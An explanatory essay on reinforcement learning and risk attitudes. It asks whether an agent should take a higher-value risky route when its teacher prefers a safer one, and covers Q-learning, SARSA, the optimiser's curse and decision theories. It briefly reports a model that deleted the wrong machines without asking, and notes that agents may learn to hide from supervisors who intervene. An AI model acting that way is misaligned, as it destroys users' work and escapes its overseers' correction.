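# Whether a learning agent should take the highest-value route when its teacher prefers a safer one

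## An agent, a teacher and two routes to one goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. In much of machine learning, a person supplies the right answer for each example, but here the program receives a number as its reward and shifts towards the actions that earned high numbers. Researchers have used the method to train game players, walking robots and language models. A person often helps by praising or correcting what the program does, or by picking the better of two attempts.

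A short, dangerous route to a goal may have a higher average value than a long, safe one, even though the teacher prefers the safe one. What the agent should do then depends partly on why the teacher's preference differs from the ranking by average value, and partly on how much of the teacher's reasoning the agent can infer from the feedback.

### A robot on a grid

In a simple example, a robot moves across a floor of square tiles, one of which has a charging dock. The program that steers the robot is the agent. Its state is the tile the robot is on. More generally, a state includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In each state, the agent chooses an action, which here is a step north, south, east or west. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number, positive or negative.

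The designer defines the task by choosing the rewards. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) write that a robot learning to escape a maze usually receives −1 for every step until it gets out, so a quick escape scores higher than a slow one. If the designer instead gave +1 for getting out and nothing otherwise, every escape would earn the same total, however long the robot wandered first.

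The return is the sum of the rewards over one whole attempt. If reaching the dock earns a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 1, a six-step trip has a return of 4. Many systems also discount rewards, shrinking them by a fixed factor for each step of delay so that sooner rewards count for more. Tasks that end after a few steps don't need discounting.

A return belongs to an attempt that has already run its course. A value is a forecast, the return to expect on average from a given state, or from a given action in that state:

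v(s) = the average return, starting in state s and following the policy from there

q(s, a) = the average return, starting in state s, taking action a, and following the policy after that

Both definitions must include the policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, because a tile's value depends on what the robot does after leaving it. Sutton and Barto give the example of a grid of 25 tiles on which the robot moves at random, loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge, and counts a reward at nine tenths as much for each step it is delayed. The robot earns a reward of 10 for leaving one special tile, but that tile's value is only 8.8, because every exit puts the robot beside an edge, which it often bumps into. Leaving another tile earns 5, and that tile's value is 5.3 because its exits lead somewhere better. Both tiles would have higher values under a more sensible policy.

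An agent can estimate values by keeping a running average of the returns that follow each action on each tile. With enough visits, the averages approach the true values. The agent can then choose the actions with the highest averages more often and keep averaging under the improved policy. In this way it searches for the highest-value route, which is the one with the greatest expected return, given the rewards and the agent's estimates of what will happen along the way.

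Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Their example is chess, where an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The advice seems plainly right for chess, but it is harder to apply when someone cares which way a robot goes round a stairwell, because it is not obvious whether avoiding the stairs is part of the goal or part of the method.

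### The teacher's side

Designers often cannot write down a good reward at all. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for many real problems this is as hard as solving the problem itself. They imagine a household robot that arrives in a new home already able to walk and grasp, and that still has to learn where its owners keep things and which behaviours they want it to avoid. The owners become its teachers. A teacher, in this sense, is anyone whose feedback trains or oversees the agent, and the feedback can take several forms:

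- A score is a mark for a whole attempt, say 7 out of 10 for one trip to the dock.
- Praise and punishment are a quick "good" or "bad" for a single step, while the robot is still on its way.
- In a comparison, the teacher watches clips of two attempts and picks the better one.
- In a demonstration, the teacher steers the robot to the dock to show how the trip should go.
- A correction starts from something the robot did and improves on it, as when the teacher takes hold of the robot at the third tile and turns it away from the edge.

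These carry different amounts of information. A score assigns a number to one attempt, whereas a comparison only ranks two. A correction always relates to something the robot has tried, but a demonstration may not. Developers of language models rely mostly on comparisons because they assume people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score either one.

An agent often learns from a teacher's feedback through a reward model, a separate program that learns to predict the teacher's judgements. The agent then treats those predictions as its reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested this with six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts that had supplied it. In others, the agents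 did much worse than agents that learned from the true reward.

Each of their simulated teachers scored an attempt by adding up what it had earned under a hidden reward. Such teachers are convenient for an experiment, but they judge a route only by its total. Unlike people, they cannot consider a route too dangerous to use when its average is good.

### The short route and the long one

There is now a drop beside the robot's path. Reaching the dock adds 20 to the return, and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps along the edge of the drop, and a long route takes ten steps well away from it. The robot goes over the edge on 3% of short trips, which ends the attempt with a return of −100. It never falls on the long route.

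| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 10 |
| Return if the robot reaches the dock | 20 − 4 = 16 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Chance of a fall | 3% | none |
| Return after a fall | −100 | does not arise |
| Value | 0.97 × 16 − 0.03 × 100 = 12.52 | 10 |

The short route yields 2.52 more per trip than the safer one. Over a hundred trips, it yields about 1,252 compared with 1,000, and the agent falls down the drop on three of those trips on average.

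The short route's advantage depends on the chance of a fall, here 3%. If that chance is p, the short route is worth 16 − 116p, because a fall turns a return of 16 into one of −100. This equals the long route's 10 when p is 6/116, or about 5.2%, which is roughly one trip in 19. The six steps saved outweigh the risk of falling only when p is below that figure. A robot would have trouble telling 3% from 5.2% by experience, because even if the true rate were 5.2%, it would see three falls or fewer in a hundred short trips nearly a quarter of the time.

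So the agent's estimate favours the short route. Its teacher, who knows about the drop, wants the long one.

In the *On-Policy Learning* section of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth mention a robot whose best path runs near the top of a flight of stairs. The path is fine for a robot that has finished learning and always makes the move it intends, but dangerous for one that still occasionally takes a random step to explore.

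*Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, by Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, is the closest published work to the two-route example. They built a small grid with two routes to a goal worth 10, one of them lined with pits worth −10. They also wrote simulated teachers with different preferences. Some encouraged only the route away from the pits, some steered the agent along the pits, and one approved of any move that lay on either route. The teachers commented on about three moves in ten.

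Across a thousand runs, the agents with cautious teachers learned fastest. Agents whose teachers pushed them along the pits also learned faster than agents whose teacher approved of both routes. With one of the risk-loving teachers, the agent's average reward stayed measurably below the best possible until about the 109th attempt, compared with about the 177th for the teacher who approved of both routes. Sahni and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a teacher who insists on one route leaves the agent much less of the grid to learn.

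But on their grid, moves always worked as intended, so both routes had the same value once the agent had learned its way around. The agent could follow the teacher's preference without losing anything, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent should do when following its teacher lowers the value of each trip by 2.52.

A software agent asked to clear out old files or machines faces a similar choice between deleting at once and checking first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to delete three remote machines but could not find them. It ran its clean-up on three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the later model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

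### What the disagreement leaves open

An agent's reward and its estimates rank the short route above the long one, but the teacher whose feedback trains the agent ranks them the other way round. Which route the agent should take depends on what each ranking is based on.

The robot ranks the routes using the reward numbers, an estimated chance of falling, and the practice of judging a route by its average. The teacher may disagree with any of these. A teacher who believes the robot falls on 8% of short trips will value the short route at 6.72 and choose the long route, using the same arithmetic as the robot. Another may accept the 3% but think −100 is far too small a penalty for a fall. A third may accept every number in the table and still not want to swap a sure 10 for a gamble that averages 12.52, much as people buy insurance knowing that the insurer expects to profit. More test trips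 could settle whether the chance of falling is 3% or 8%, but not whether the gamble is worth taking.

The agent can't see the teacher's ranking and has to infer it from scores, praise, comparisons and other feedback, which can be hard to interpret. Praise for a trip along the long route is equally consistent with a teacher who fears the drop, one who likes the robot to pass through the kitchen, and one who praises any trip that ends at the dock. Trips along the short route don't often reveal the danger either. Ten in a row will pass without a fall about 74% of the time, and a teacher who scores trips by their outcomes will then rate all ten as quick successes.

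Even if the agent knew exactly what its teacher preferred and why, it would still need a reason to defer, meaning to act on that preference when it estimates that the other route has a higher value. If the robot's numbers are right and complete, deferring loses 2.52 on every trip. If the teacher is right that the chance of a fall is 8%, deferring gains 3.28. If the teacher has simply considered a fair gamble and declined it, neither of them has made a mistake that better data could correct, and the answer depends on whose attitude to risk the robot ought to act on.

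## What makes a route the highest-value one

In the running example, the value of each route depends on the rewards the designer chose, how the robot will move after each step, and an estimate of how often it falls. Some disagreements between an agent and its teacher come from the agent using the wrong inputs and disappear once it uses the right ones.

### The cliff-walking problem

Sutton and Barto's textbook has a standard example called cliff walking, set on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten tiles between them are a cliff. Every step earns a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start, where the same attempt continues. Moves always work as intended, and there is no discounting.

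The shortest path goes up one tile, along the edge of the cliff, and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, so its return is −13. An agent that always makes the best move never falls, so the edge path is its highest-value route.

A designer who wanted more caution could penalize the agent for being near the cliff. An extra penalty of half a point on each of the ten edge tiles would lower the edge path's return from −13 to −18, below the −15 of a path one row further back. A bigger penalty for falling would not help on this grid. Even with a penalty of a million, the edge path would still return −13, because an agent that follows it never steps into the cliff.

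An agent that is still learning, however, does not always make the best move, because it has to explore, or try other moves to find out where they lead. In the textbook's experiment, the agent makes the move with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random, so on any tile it has a 2.5% chance of a random step down. The chance of passing all ten edge tiles without one is 0.975^10, or about 0.78, so the agent falls on roughly 22% of trips.

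| Path | Steps | Return with no random moves | Chance of a random fall while crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | −13 | about 22% |
| One row back | 15 | −15 | about 0.6% |
| Along the top row | 17 | −17 | almost none |

One row back, a fall takes two random steps down in succession, provided the agent steps away from the edge after the first. (Every path also shares a small risk on the starting tile, where a step to the right goes into the cliff.)

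### Q-learning and SARSA

Whether an agent learns to walk along the edge depends on how it treats its own random moves. Q-learning and SARSA are two common learning methods that differ on exactly this point. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), for the value of taking action a on tile s, and both adjust one entry after every step:

| Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|
| Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ] | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] |

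Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the tile the agent reaches. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 on the cliff grid. The rules differ only in which estimate they use for the next tile. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all available actions b, while SARSA uses the estimate for a′, the action the agent actually takes there. SARSA is named after the five items used in each update: state, action, reward, state, action.

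Suppose the agent steps right along the edge and lands on another edge tile, seven steps from the goal. On that tile, the estimate is −7 for going right and −113 for going down, which incurs the penalty of 100 and leaves another 13 steps from the start. Q-learning moves its estimate for the step just taken towards −1 − 7 = −8, whatever the agent does next. SARSA usually does much the same, but one time in 40 the agent's next move is a random step down, and SARSA then moves the estimate towards −114. These random steps put SARSA's average about 2.65 below Q-learning's. Something similar happens on every edge tile, and the differences add up along the row because each tile's estimate feeds into the one before it. SARSA therefore learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

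Both methods are correct, because they estimate the values of different policies. Q-learning, an off-policy method, estimates the value of the best policy, whatever the agent does while it learns. SARSA, an on-policy method, estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves.

In the textbook's graph of 500 attempts, the Q-learning agent levels off at a return of about −50 per attempt and the SARSA agent at about −25. The fall rate roughly accounts for the gap. An agent that falls on 22% of crossings, and has to start again each time, falls 0.29 times on average before it reaches the goal. The falls lower its return by 29 points and the steps by 13, and detours and repeated steps account for most of the remaining loss. The Q-learning agent has correct values for the best policy, but it gets a much lower return during learning because it isn't following that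 policy yet.

If the designer phases out the random moves, both agents end up on the edge path. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) proved that SARSA reaches the best policy when exploration fades slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. One schedule that works is to make the chance of a random move on a tile inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has visited it. The paper also proved that if exploration continues at a fixed rate, SARSA finds the best policy among those that explore at that rate; Q-learning in general does not. On the cliff grid, the edge path has a higher value than the top-row path only when fewer than about 1.5% of moves are random.

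### When the best move depends on later mistakes

John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, was among the first to point out that the best move for an agent that still explores can differ from the best move for one that has stopped. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state problem. In one state, the first of two actions is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, so the second becomes the better action.

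The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* has an example with wider margins, in which going up from the starting tile leads quickly to a reward but passes a wall with a penalty of 100 for hitting it. Q-learning values going up at 23.28 and going right at 19.48. With 20% random moves, SARSA values going right more highly, at 9.27 against 7.90 for going up. With 10% random moves, it values going up more highly, at 13.95 against 13.04. A teacher who steers the agent to the right is therefore correct when 20% of moves are random and wrong when 10% are, although the building and the rewards are the same.

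This suggests choosing the method according to whether the agent learns before or during use. The lecture slides *Intelligent Systems (AI-2)* (2021) recommend Q-learning with entirely random moves for an agent that learns before use, when falls don't matter, and SARSA with gradually fewer random moves for one that learns during use.

Unlike slips caused by exploration, slips caused by the environment continue after the agent stops exploring, so they can change which route has the highest value. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses a version of the cliff grid in which every sideways move along the edge has a 20% chance of sliding the agent into the cliff, which ends the attempt. An agent that tried to walk the whole edge would get across only about 11% of the time. The path with the best average return is therefore one row back from the edge, even for an agent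 that never makes a random move. Q-learning would also learn to avoid this edge, because the slides change which tile the agent reaches and therefore directly affect its value estimates.

Besides exploration, a damaged motor or a supervisor taking over can make an agent's actual moves differ from the ones it selected. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever altered the agent's moves. SARSA takes the alterations into account if its updates use the action that was carried out. If they instead use an action drawn afresh from the agent's own policy, SARSA converges to the same policy as Q-learning, even though it is an on-policy method.

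Estimating a route's value from the moves actually made has drawbacks when a teacher alters those moves. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car from leaving the road during training but will not be there afterwards. If the estimates include the rescues, driving near the edge of the road looks harmless. An agent that counts interventions may also learn to avoid them, for instance by hiding from the supervisor. Q-learning creates no such incentive, but for the same reason it gives an agent no cause to avoid damaging itself. The estimates should assume that later steps follow the policy the agent will use when its choices matter, which the training data may not show.

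### The optimiser's curse

Even with the right rewards and the right policy, an agent has to estimate the value of each route from limited experience, so its estimates will contain errors. The route with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value the agent has overestimated.

Suppose a building has one safe route, which the agent knows is worth 10, and ten shortcuts, each truly worth 8. The agent estimates the value of each shortcut separately, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3. The errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest of ten such estimates is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the truth:

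8 + 1.54 × 3 ≈ 12.6

The best-looking shortcut therefore seems 2.6 better than the safe route but is actually 2 worse. At least one of the ten shortcuts will look better than the safe route about 95% of the time. With only one shortcut, the agent would make that mistake about 25% of the time.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When the options are equally good, the average overestimate of the chosen option is 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 0.85 with three. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option is never underestimated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So its overestimate is at least as large as the error on the truly best option, which averages zero.

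Ten equal shortcuts are close to the worst case. The effect weakens as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their correction (2007) raised the average overestimate from 0.22 standard deviations to 0.54. Errors that the options share also reduce the effect. If all ten shortcuts ran past the same drop and the agent's only error was in the chance of falling there, the ten estimates would rise and fall together, and the agent would be no more likely to go wrong than with one shortcut.

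Q-learning has the same problem because its update rule takes the highest of several uncertain estimates at every step. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, one move ends the attempt with a return of zero. The other leads to a tile with many actions, each worth −0.1 on average but with widely varying rewards. Early on, a Q-learning agent strongly favours the second move, since at least one of those actions nearly always looks good. A variant called double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates built from separate experience. It uses one to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value, which seems to remove the harm in this example.

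More test trips also help. Nine times as many would cut the standard deviation in the building from 3 to 1 and bring the average highest estimate down to about 9.5, but at least one shortcut would still look better than the safe route about one time in five. Re-testing only the route with the highest estimate, and ignoring its earlier trips, takes fewer trips.

Language-model agents don't always manage this well. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory with a fixed budget of noisy measurements. Three models used most of the budget for re-testing. On one set of problems, a fourth relied on single readings, and all five made worse final choices than a simple scripted strategy.

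### Correcting for the choice

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. Say the agent has learned from other buildings that shortcuts like these are worth 8 on average, and that their true values vary with a standard deviation of 2. The weight on the new estimate is then 2² / (2² + 3²), or about 0.31, and the corrected value of the best-looking shortcut is

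8 + 0.31 × (12.6 − 8) ≈ 9.4

This is below 10, so the agent takes the safe route. If the prior information is accurate, choosing by corrected values removes the curse. Ben-Haim asks where such information is supposed to come from, and in this example the agent's choice depends on it. If the agent had assumed a standard deviation of 3 for the true values, the weight would have been a half and the corrected value 10.3, so the agent would have taken the shortcut.

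*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first round, most rewrites made the model worse.

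In a separate analysis, Hu and Tang shrank the winning rewrites' measured advantages much as in the calculation above. With 16 questions, this brought the average to within 0.6 points of the true value, compared with 5 points before. But the more accurate estimates didn't lead to better choices over complete runs. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried, including one built on this correction, beat keeping whatever scored best.

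Standard checks may miss the problem too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses about 30,000 observations to examine methods for matching refugees to places to live. The methods predicted large, stable gains that were entirely spurious, although the underlying models had passed the usual accuracy tests. A model can be accurate across all the options and still be wrong about the few that an optimiser selects.

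### Which disagreements disappear

A teacher may keep a robot away from a drop while the robot still makes random moves. A Q-learning agent may estimate that the route along the edge has the highest value, but its estimates are for a robot that never moves at random. The teacher's route can have the higher value when it is calculated for the robot as it actually moves. In the running example, suppose the 3% chance of a fall had come from trips without random moves. A robot that made 10% of its moves at random would then fall on about 12% of short trips, and the long route would be clearly better. The teacher's reason no longer applies once the random moves stop. A worn wheel or a wet floor would be a lasting reason, and a correct estimate would include it.

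A disagreement over rescues can disappear in the same way. If the robot has only ever taken the short route with someone there to rescue it, its record of safe trips is little evidence that it would be safe alone. The teacher may be estimating the route's value for a robot travelling alone, while the agent is estimating it for one that can be rescued.

A teacher may also distrust a shortcut simply because it had the highest estimated value among many candidates. That is a sound reason to lower the estimate, and the teacher's memory of earlier shortcuts that disappointed may be the prior information the agent lacks. After correcting the estimate, the agent may well prefer the safe route itself. If the shortcut still comes out ahead in new trials, the teacher no longer has this reason to distrust it.

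A teacher may accept the 3% estimate of the chance of a fall and still prefer the safer route. The estimate may already include every slip the robot will make, and it may come from new trips along a route that wasn't chosen for its score. But the teacher may think the penalty for a fall is too small, or may not want to take the risk.

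## What a preference for the safer route can mean

Four people watch the robot set off along the edge of the drop, and each tells it to take the long route instead. They agree that the long route is worth 10. The robot values the short route at 12.52, which already accounts for every slip it will make. Each person has a different reason for the instruction, and that reason determines what, if anything, is wrong with the robot's figure.

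### Four reasons for one instruction

A pessimistic teacher believes that the robot falls on 8% of short trips rather than 3%, which lowers the teacher's estimate of the short route's value to 6.72. The teacher and the robot have the same goals but disagree about how often the robot falls.

Another teacher accepts the 3% figure but thinks a fall is much worse than −100, perhaps because people walk underneath. If a fall counts as −300, the short route is worth 0.97 × 16 − 0.03 × 300 = 6.52. The long route is better if a fall counts as anything below −184.

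A risk-averse teacher accepts both the 3% and the −100 and still doesn't want the gamble. Economists describe such a person with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good the person finds it. One such function, with x as the return of a trip, is

u(x) = −exp(−0.02x)

The teacher's utilities are all negative, but only their order and spacing matter. The quick trip, with a return of 16, has a utility of −0.73, the slow trip −0.82 and the fall −7.39. The fall is about 18 times as far below the slow trip as the quick trip is above it when measured in returns, and about 71 times as far when measured in this teacher's utility. The short route's average utility is 0.97 × (−0.73) + 0.03 × (−7.39) = −0.93, which is lower than the long route's −0.82.

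A sure return of about 3.8 would also have a utility of −0.93, so the teacher values it as much as the short route's gamble. This return is the short route's certainty equivalent. It is 8.7 below the route's average return, a gap that economists call the risk premium.

The last teacher has a rule that the robot must not go near the drop. This teacher hasn't worked out a value for the short route and doesn't need one.

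### Putting up a railing

Now suppose the building's owner puts up a railing that cuts the chance of a fall to 0.1%. The robot's estimate of the short route's value rises to 15.88.

| Reason for preferring the long route | Short route at 3% | Short route with the railing | Chance of a fall below which the teacher accepts the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the chance of a fall is 8% | 6.72 | 15.88 if the teacher accepts the new figure | 5.2% |
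| Counts a fall as −300 | 6.52 | 15.68 | 1.9% |
| Is risk-averse | 3.8 | 15.5 | 1.4% |
| Has a rule against going near the drop | ruled out | ruled out | none |

The teacher who counts a fall as −300 and the risk-averse teacher now both want the short route. A robot that had learned only that its teacher prefers the long route would keep taking it, and each trip would be more than five points worse for either teacher.

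A pessimist who thinks the railing is flimsy may still put the chance of a fall at 8% per trip, and then nothing has changed. But 50 trips past the railing without a fall would be hard to reconcile with that estimate, because the chance of such a run would be only 1.5%.

A strict rule against going near the drop applies even with the railing, and would still apply if the robot were proven unable to fall. Some people keep the rule because small risks are difficult to check, whereas anyone can see whether the robot is near the drop. A hundred trips without a fall are expected if the risk of falling is 0.1% per trip, but they would also happen 37% of the time if the risk were 1%. People who keep the rule for this reason should relax it if they get enough evidence that the risk is small.

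### Risk aversion as the shape of a utility function

The risk-averse teacher's calculation comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. Its best-known foundation is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They started from four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles:

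- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: giving two gambles the same chance of being replaced by the same third gamble doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if comparing the average utility of each option. Continuity also gives a way to measure these utilities. If a fall has a utility of 0 and a quick trip has a utility of 1, the utility of a sure return of 10 is the minimum chance of a quick trip at which the teacher would accept a gamble between a quick trip and a fall instead. For the risk-averse teacher, that chance is 98.6%, so the sure return has a utility of 0.986. The short route succeeds 97% of the time, so its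 utility is 0.97 and the teacher prefers the sure return. Someone who averages returns would accept the gamble at 94.8%, and so would prefer the short route.

A strict rule breaks the continuity condition, because no chance of success is high enough to make up for a risk of going near the drop. A lexicographic utility can represent such a rule. It compares options on one measure first and uses a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. This is awkward when applied to chances, because if the long route had a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the robot near the drop, the teacher would have to prefer any route with a smaller chance, however slow it was.

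In expected utility theory, an agent is risk-averse if its utility function flattens as returns rise, so that each extra point adds less utility than the one before. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2013), a reprint of a 1964 paper, introduced the standard measure of how strongly the function bends. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, write this measure as −u″/u′, the rate at which the function's slope falls divided by the slope. For the teacher's utility function, it is 0.02 at every return.

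Pratt also showed that for small gambles the risk premium is roughly half this number times the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the building has an unreliable lift, and a trip takes either 4 steps or 16 with equal chances, for a return of 16 or 4. The average return is 10 and the variance is 36, so the approximate premium is 0.36. The exact certainty equivalent is 9.64, so the approximation is nearly perfect. For the short route, the approximation gives 3.9, less than half the true premium of 8.7, because the variance doesn't reflect how steeply utility drops towards a return of −100.

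Two teachers who agree about the drop can also disagree about the lift. A teacher who merely counts a fall as −300 doesn't object to the lift, because nobody falls, and values it at 10, but the risk-averse teacher would rather walk.

If this theory fully describes the risk-averse teacher, then the long route is the highest-value route by the teacher's own measure, and the robot's error comes from its reward rather than its method. For these two routes, changing the penalty for a fall from −100 to about −416 makes the average returns rank the routes as this teacher does, whatever the chance of a fall. That change would not help with the lift. To match the teacher there too, the designer would have to withhold all reward until the end of the trip and then give a reward equal to the utility of the whole return. The robot would also have to keep track of its return so far, since the same step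 can matter more after a bad start.

### Can curvature explain caution?

Some people prefer a safer option because each additional unit of a good adds less utility for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is someone who loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup, and so prefers a sure cup to an even chance of none or two. Another person enjoys the second cup as much as the first but still prefers the sure cup, because a guaranteed minimum matters more to them than a possible extra. Expected utility theory can account for both preferences only by assuming that each person gets less from the second cup than from the first, which is false of the second person.

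Putting all caution into the curve also implies strange choices at higher stakes. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If a person always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are, expected utility theory implies that they would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Similarly, the risk-averse teacher gives up only 0.36 to avoid the lift, but the same function implies that the teacher would refuse an even chance of losing 35 points or gaining a billion.

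Defenders of the theory can reply that risk is part of the outcome. Arriving safely after a trip along the edge may be worth less than 16 to a teacher who spent the trip worrying. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) offers an example for testing intuitions about this. A financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet, which pays off. If the client has still lost something of value, then the client cares about the risk itself as well as the money. In the robot's case, subtracting more than 2.52 for each trip along the unfenced edge would give the long route the higher value.

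That reply keeps the theory by adding to the list of things people value. Critics usually object that, with enough additions, the theory no longer rules out any choice.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Buchak argues that people's choices depend partly on their attitude to risk, which is separate from their beliefs and desires. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, and still differ on how much a chance of something better makes up for a risk of something worse. Buchak sees this attitude as a person's strategy for getting what they want, and holds that more than one such strategy can be rational.

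For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, the formula is

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The risk function r turns a chance into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is less than p whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the possible gain gets a weight smaller than its probability. Buchak's example is r(p) = p².

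Take a teacher with that risk function whose utility is simply the return. The worse outcome of the short route is −100, and the better one is 116 points higher:

−100 + 0.97² × 116 = −100 + 0.9409 × 116 ≈ 9.1

This value is less than 10, so the teacher chooses the long route, even though the teacher and the robot agree on how likely a fall is and how bad it would be. Squaring the chance of avoiding a fall is equivalent to making the trip twice and counting only the worse result. With the railing, the value rises to 15.8, and the teacher switches to the short route.

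The lift is worth 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 7 to this teacher, less than the unfenced short route. The teacher with the curved utility function ranks them the other way, valuing the lift at 9.64 and the short route at 3.8. Both teachers would send the robot the long way round, but a robot that had to choose between the lift and the short route would need to know which teacher it was working for.

The main support for the theory is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Offered $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. In each pair, the options differ only in that one has an 11% chance of $1 million where the other has a 10% chance of $5 million. The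 remaining 89% gives the same result under either option, so under the independence condition it cannot affect the choice, and no utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million fit both answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of the 29 people in a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky made both of these choices.

Buchak's formula allows a teacher to place extra value on certainty. With r(p) = p², raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021. No set of rewards on outcomes, averaged by probability, could reproduce all the choices of such a teacher.

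The objection that philosophers have discussed most is that such people make plans and then abandon them. The running example shows how. Ask the teacher with r(p) = p² to approve a route for the next hundred trips, judging the total return as a single gamble. Falls and safe trips partly even out over that many attempts, and the formula gives about 1,143 for the short route and 1,000 for the long one. The teacher approves the short route throughout. When twelve trips remain, the formula gives 119.6 for the short route and 120 for the long one, so the teacher cancels the rest of the plan. Nothing unexpected has happened in the meantime. (The teacher with the curved utility function has no such trouble, since each trip is worth 3.8 however many are left.)

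People who weight risk this way also sometimes refuse free information, because they foresee that learning it would lead them to a choice they don't now endorse. Buchak and others have answered both objections at length, and some defenders accept the inconsistency as harmless. It seems serious for a robot, though, because if an instruction depends on whether the teacher is thinking about one trip or a hundred, the robot has to guess which the teacher meant.

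### Prospect theory

Buchak's theory is about which preferences are reasonable, whereas cumulative prospect theory (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992, *Advances in Prospect Theory*) describes how people actually choose. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and act as if small chances were larger than they are.

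Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts. The typical student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance of winning $100 as equivalent to a sure $78. But the students were not cautious about every gamble, since they typically valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff.

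To summarise these choices, Tversky and Kahneman fitted two formulas. The first gives the value of a gain or loss of x:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The second turns a probability into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

A gamble with one gain and one loss is worth the sum of the two values, each times its weight. On the short route, counting from a return of zero, the gain of 16 has a value of 11.5 and a weight of 0.84. The loss of 100 has a value of −129.5 and a weight of 0.081:

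0.84 × 11.5 − 0.081 × 129.5 ≈ −0.8

The long route's value is 10^0.88, or about 7.6. A typical student would therefore rather have the robot stay where it is than take the short route. With the railing, the short route's value rises to about 10.1, making it the better choice.

These figures are an extrapolation, since Tversky and Kahneman found that the weighting formula fits well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Closer to zero, people may greatly overweight a chance or ignore it.

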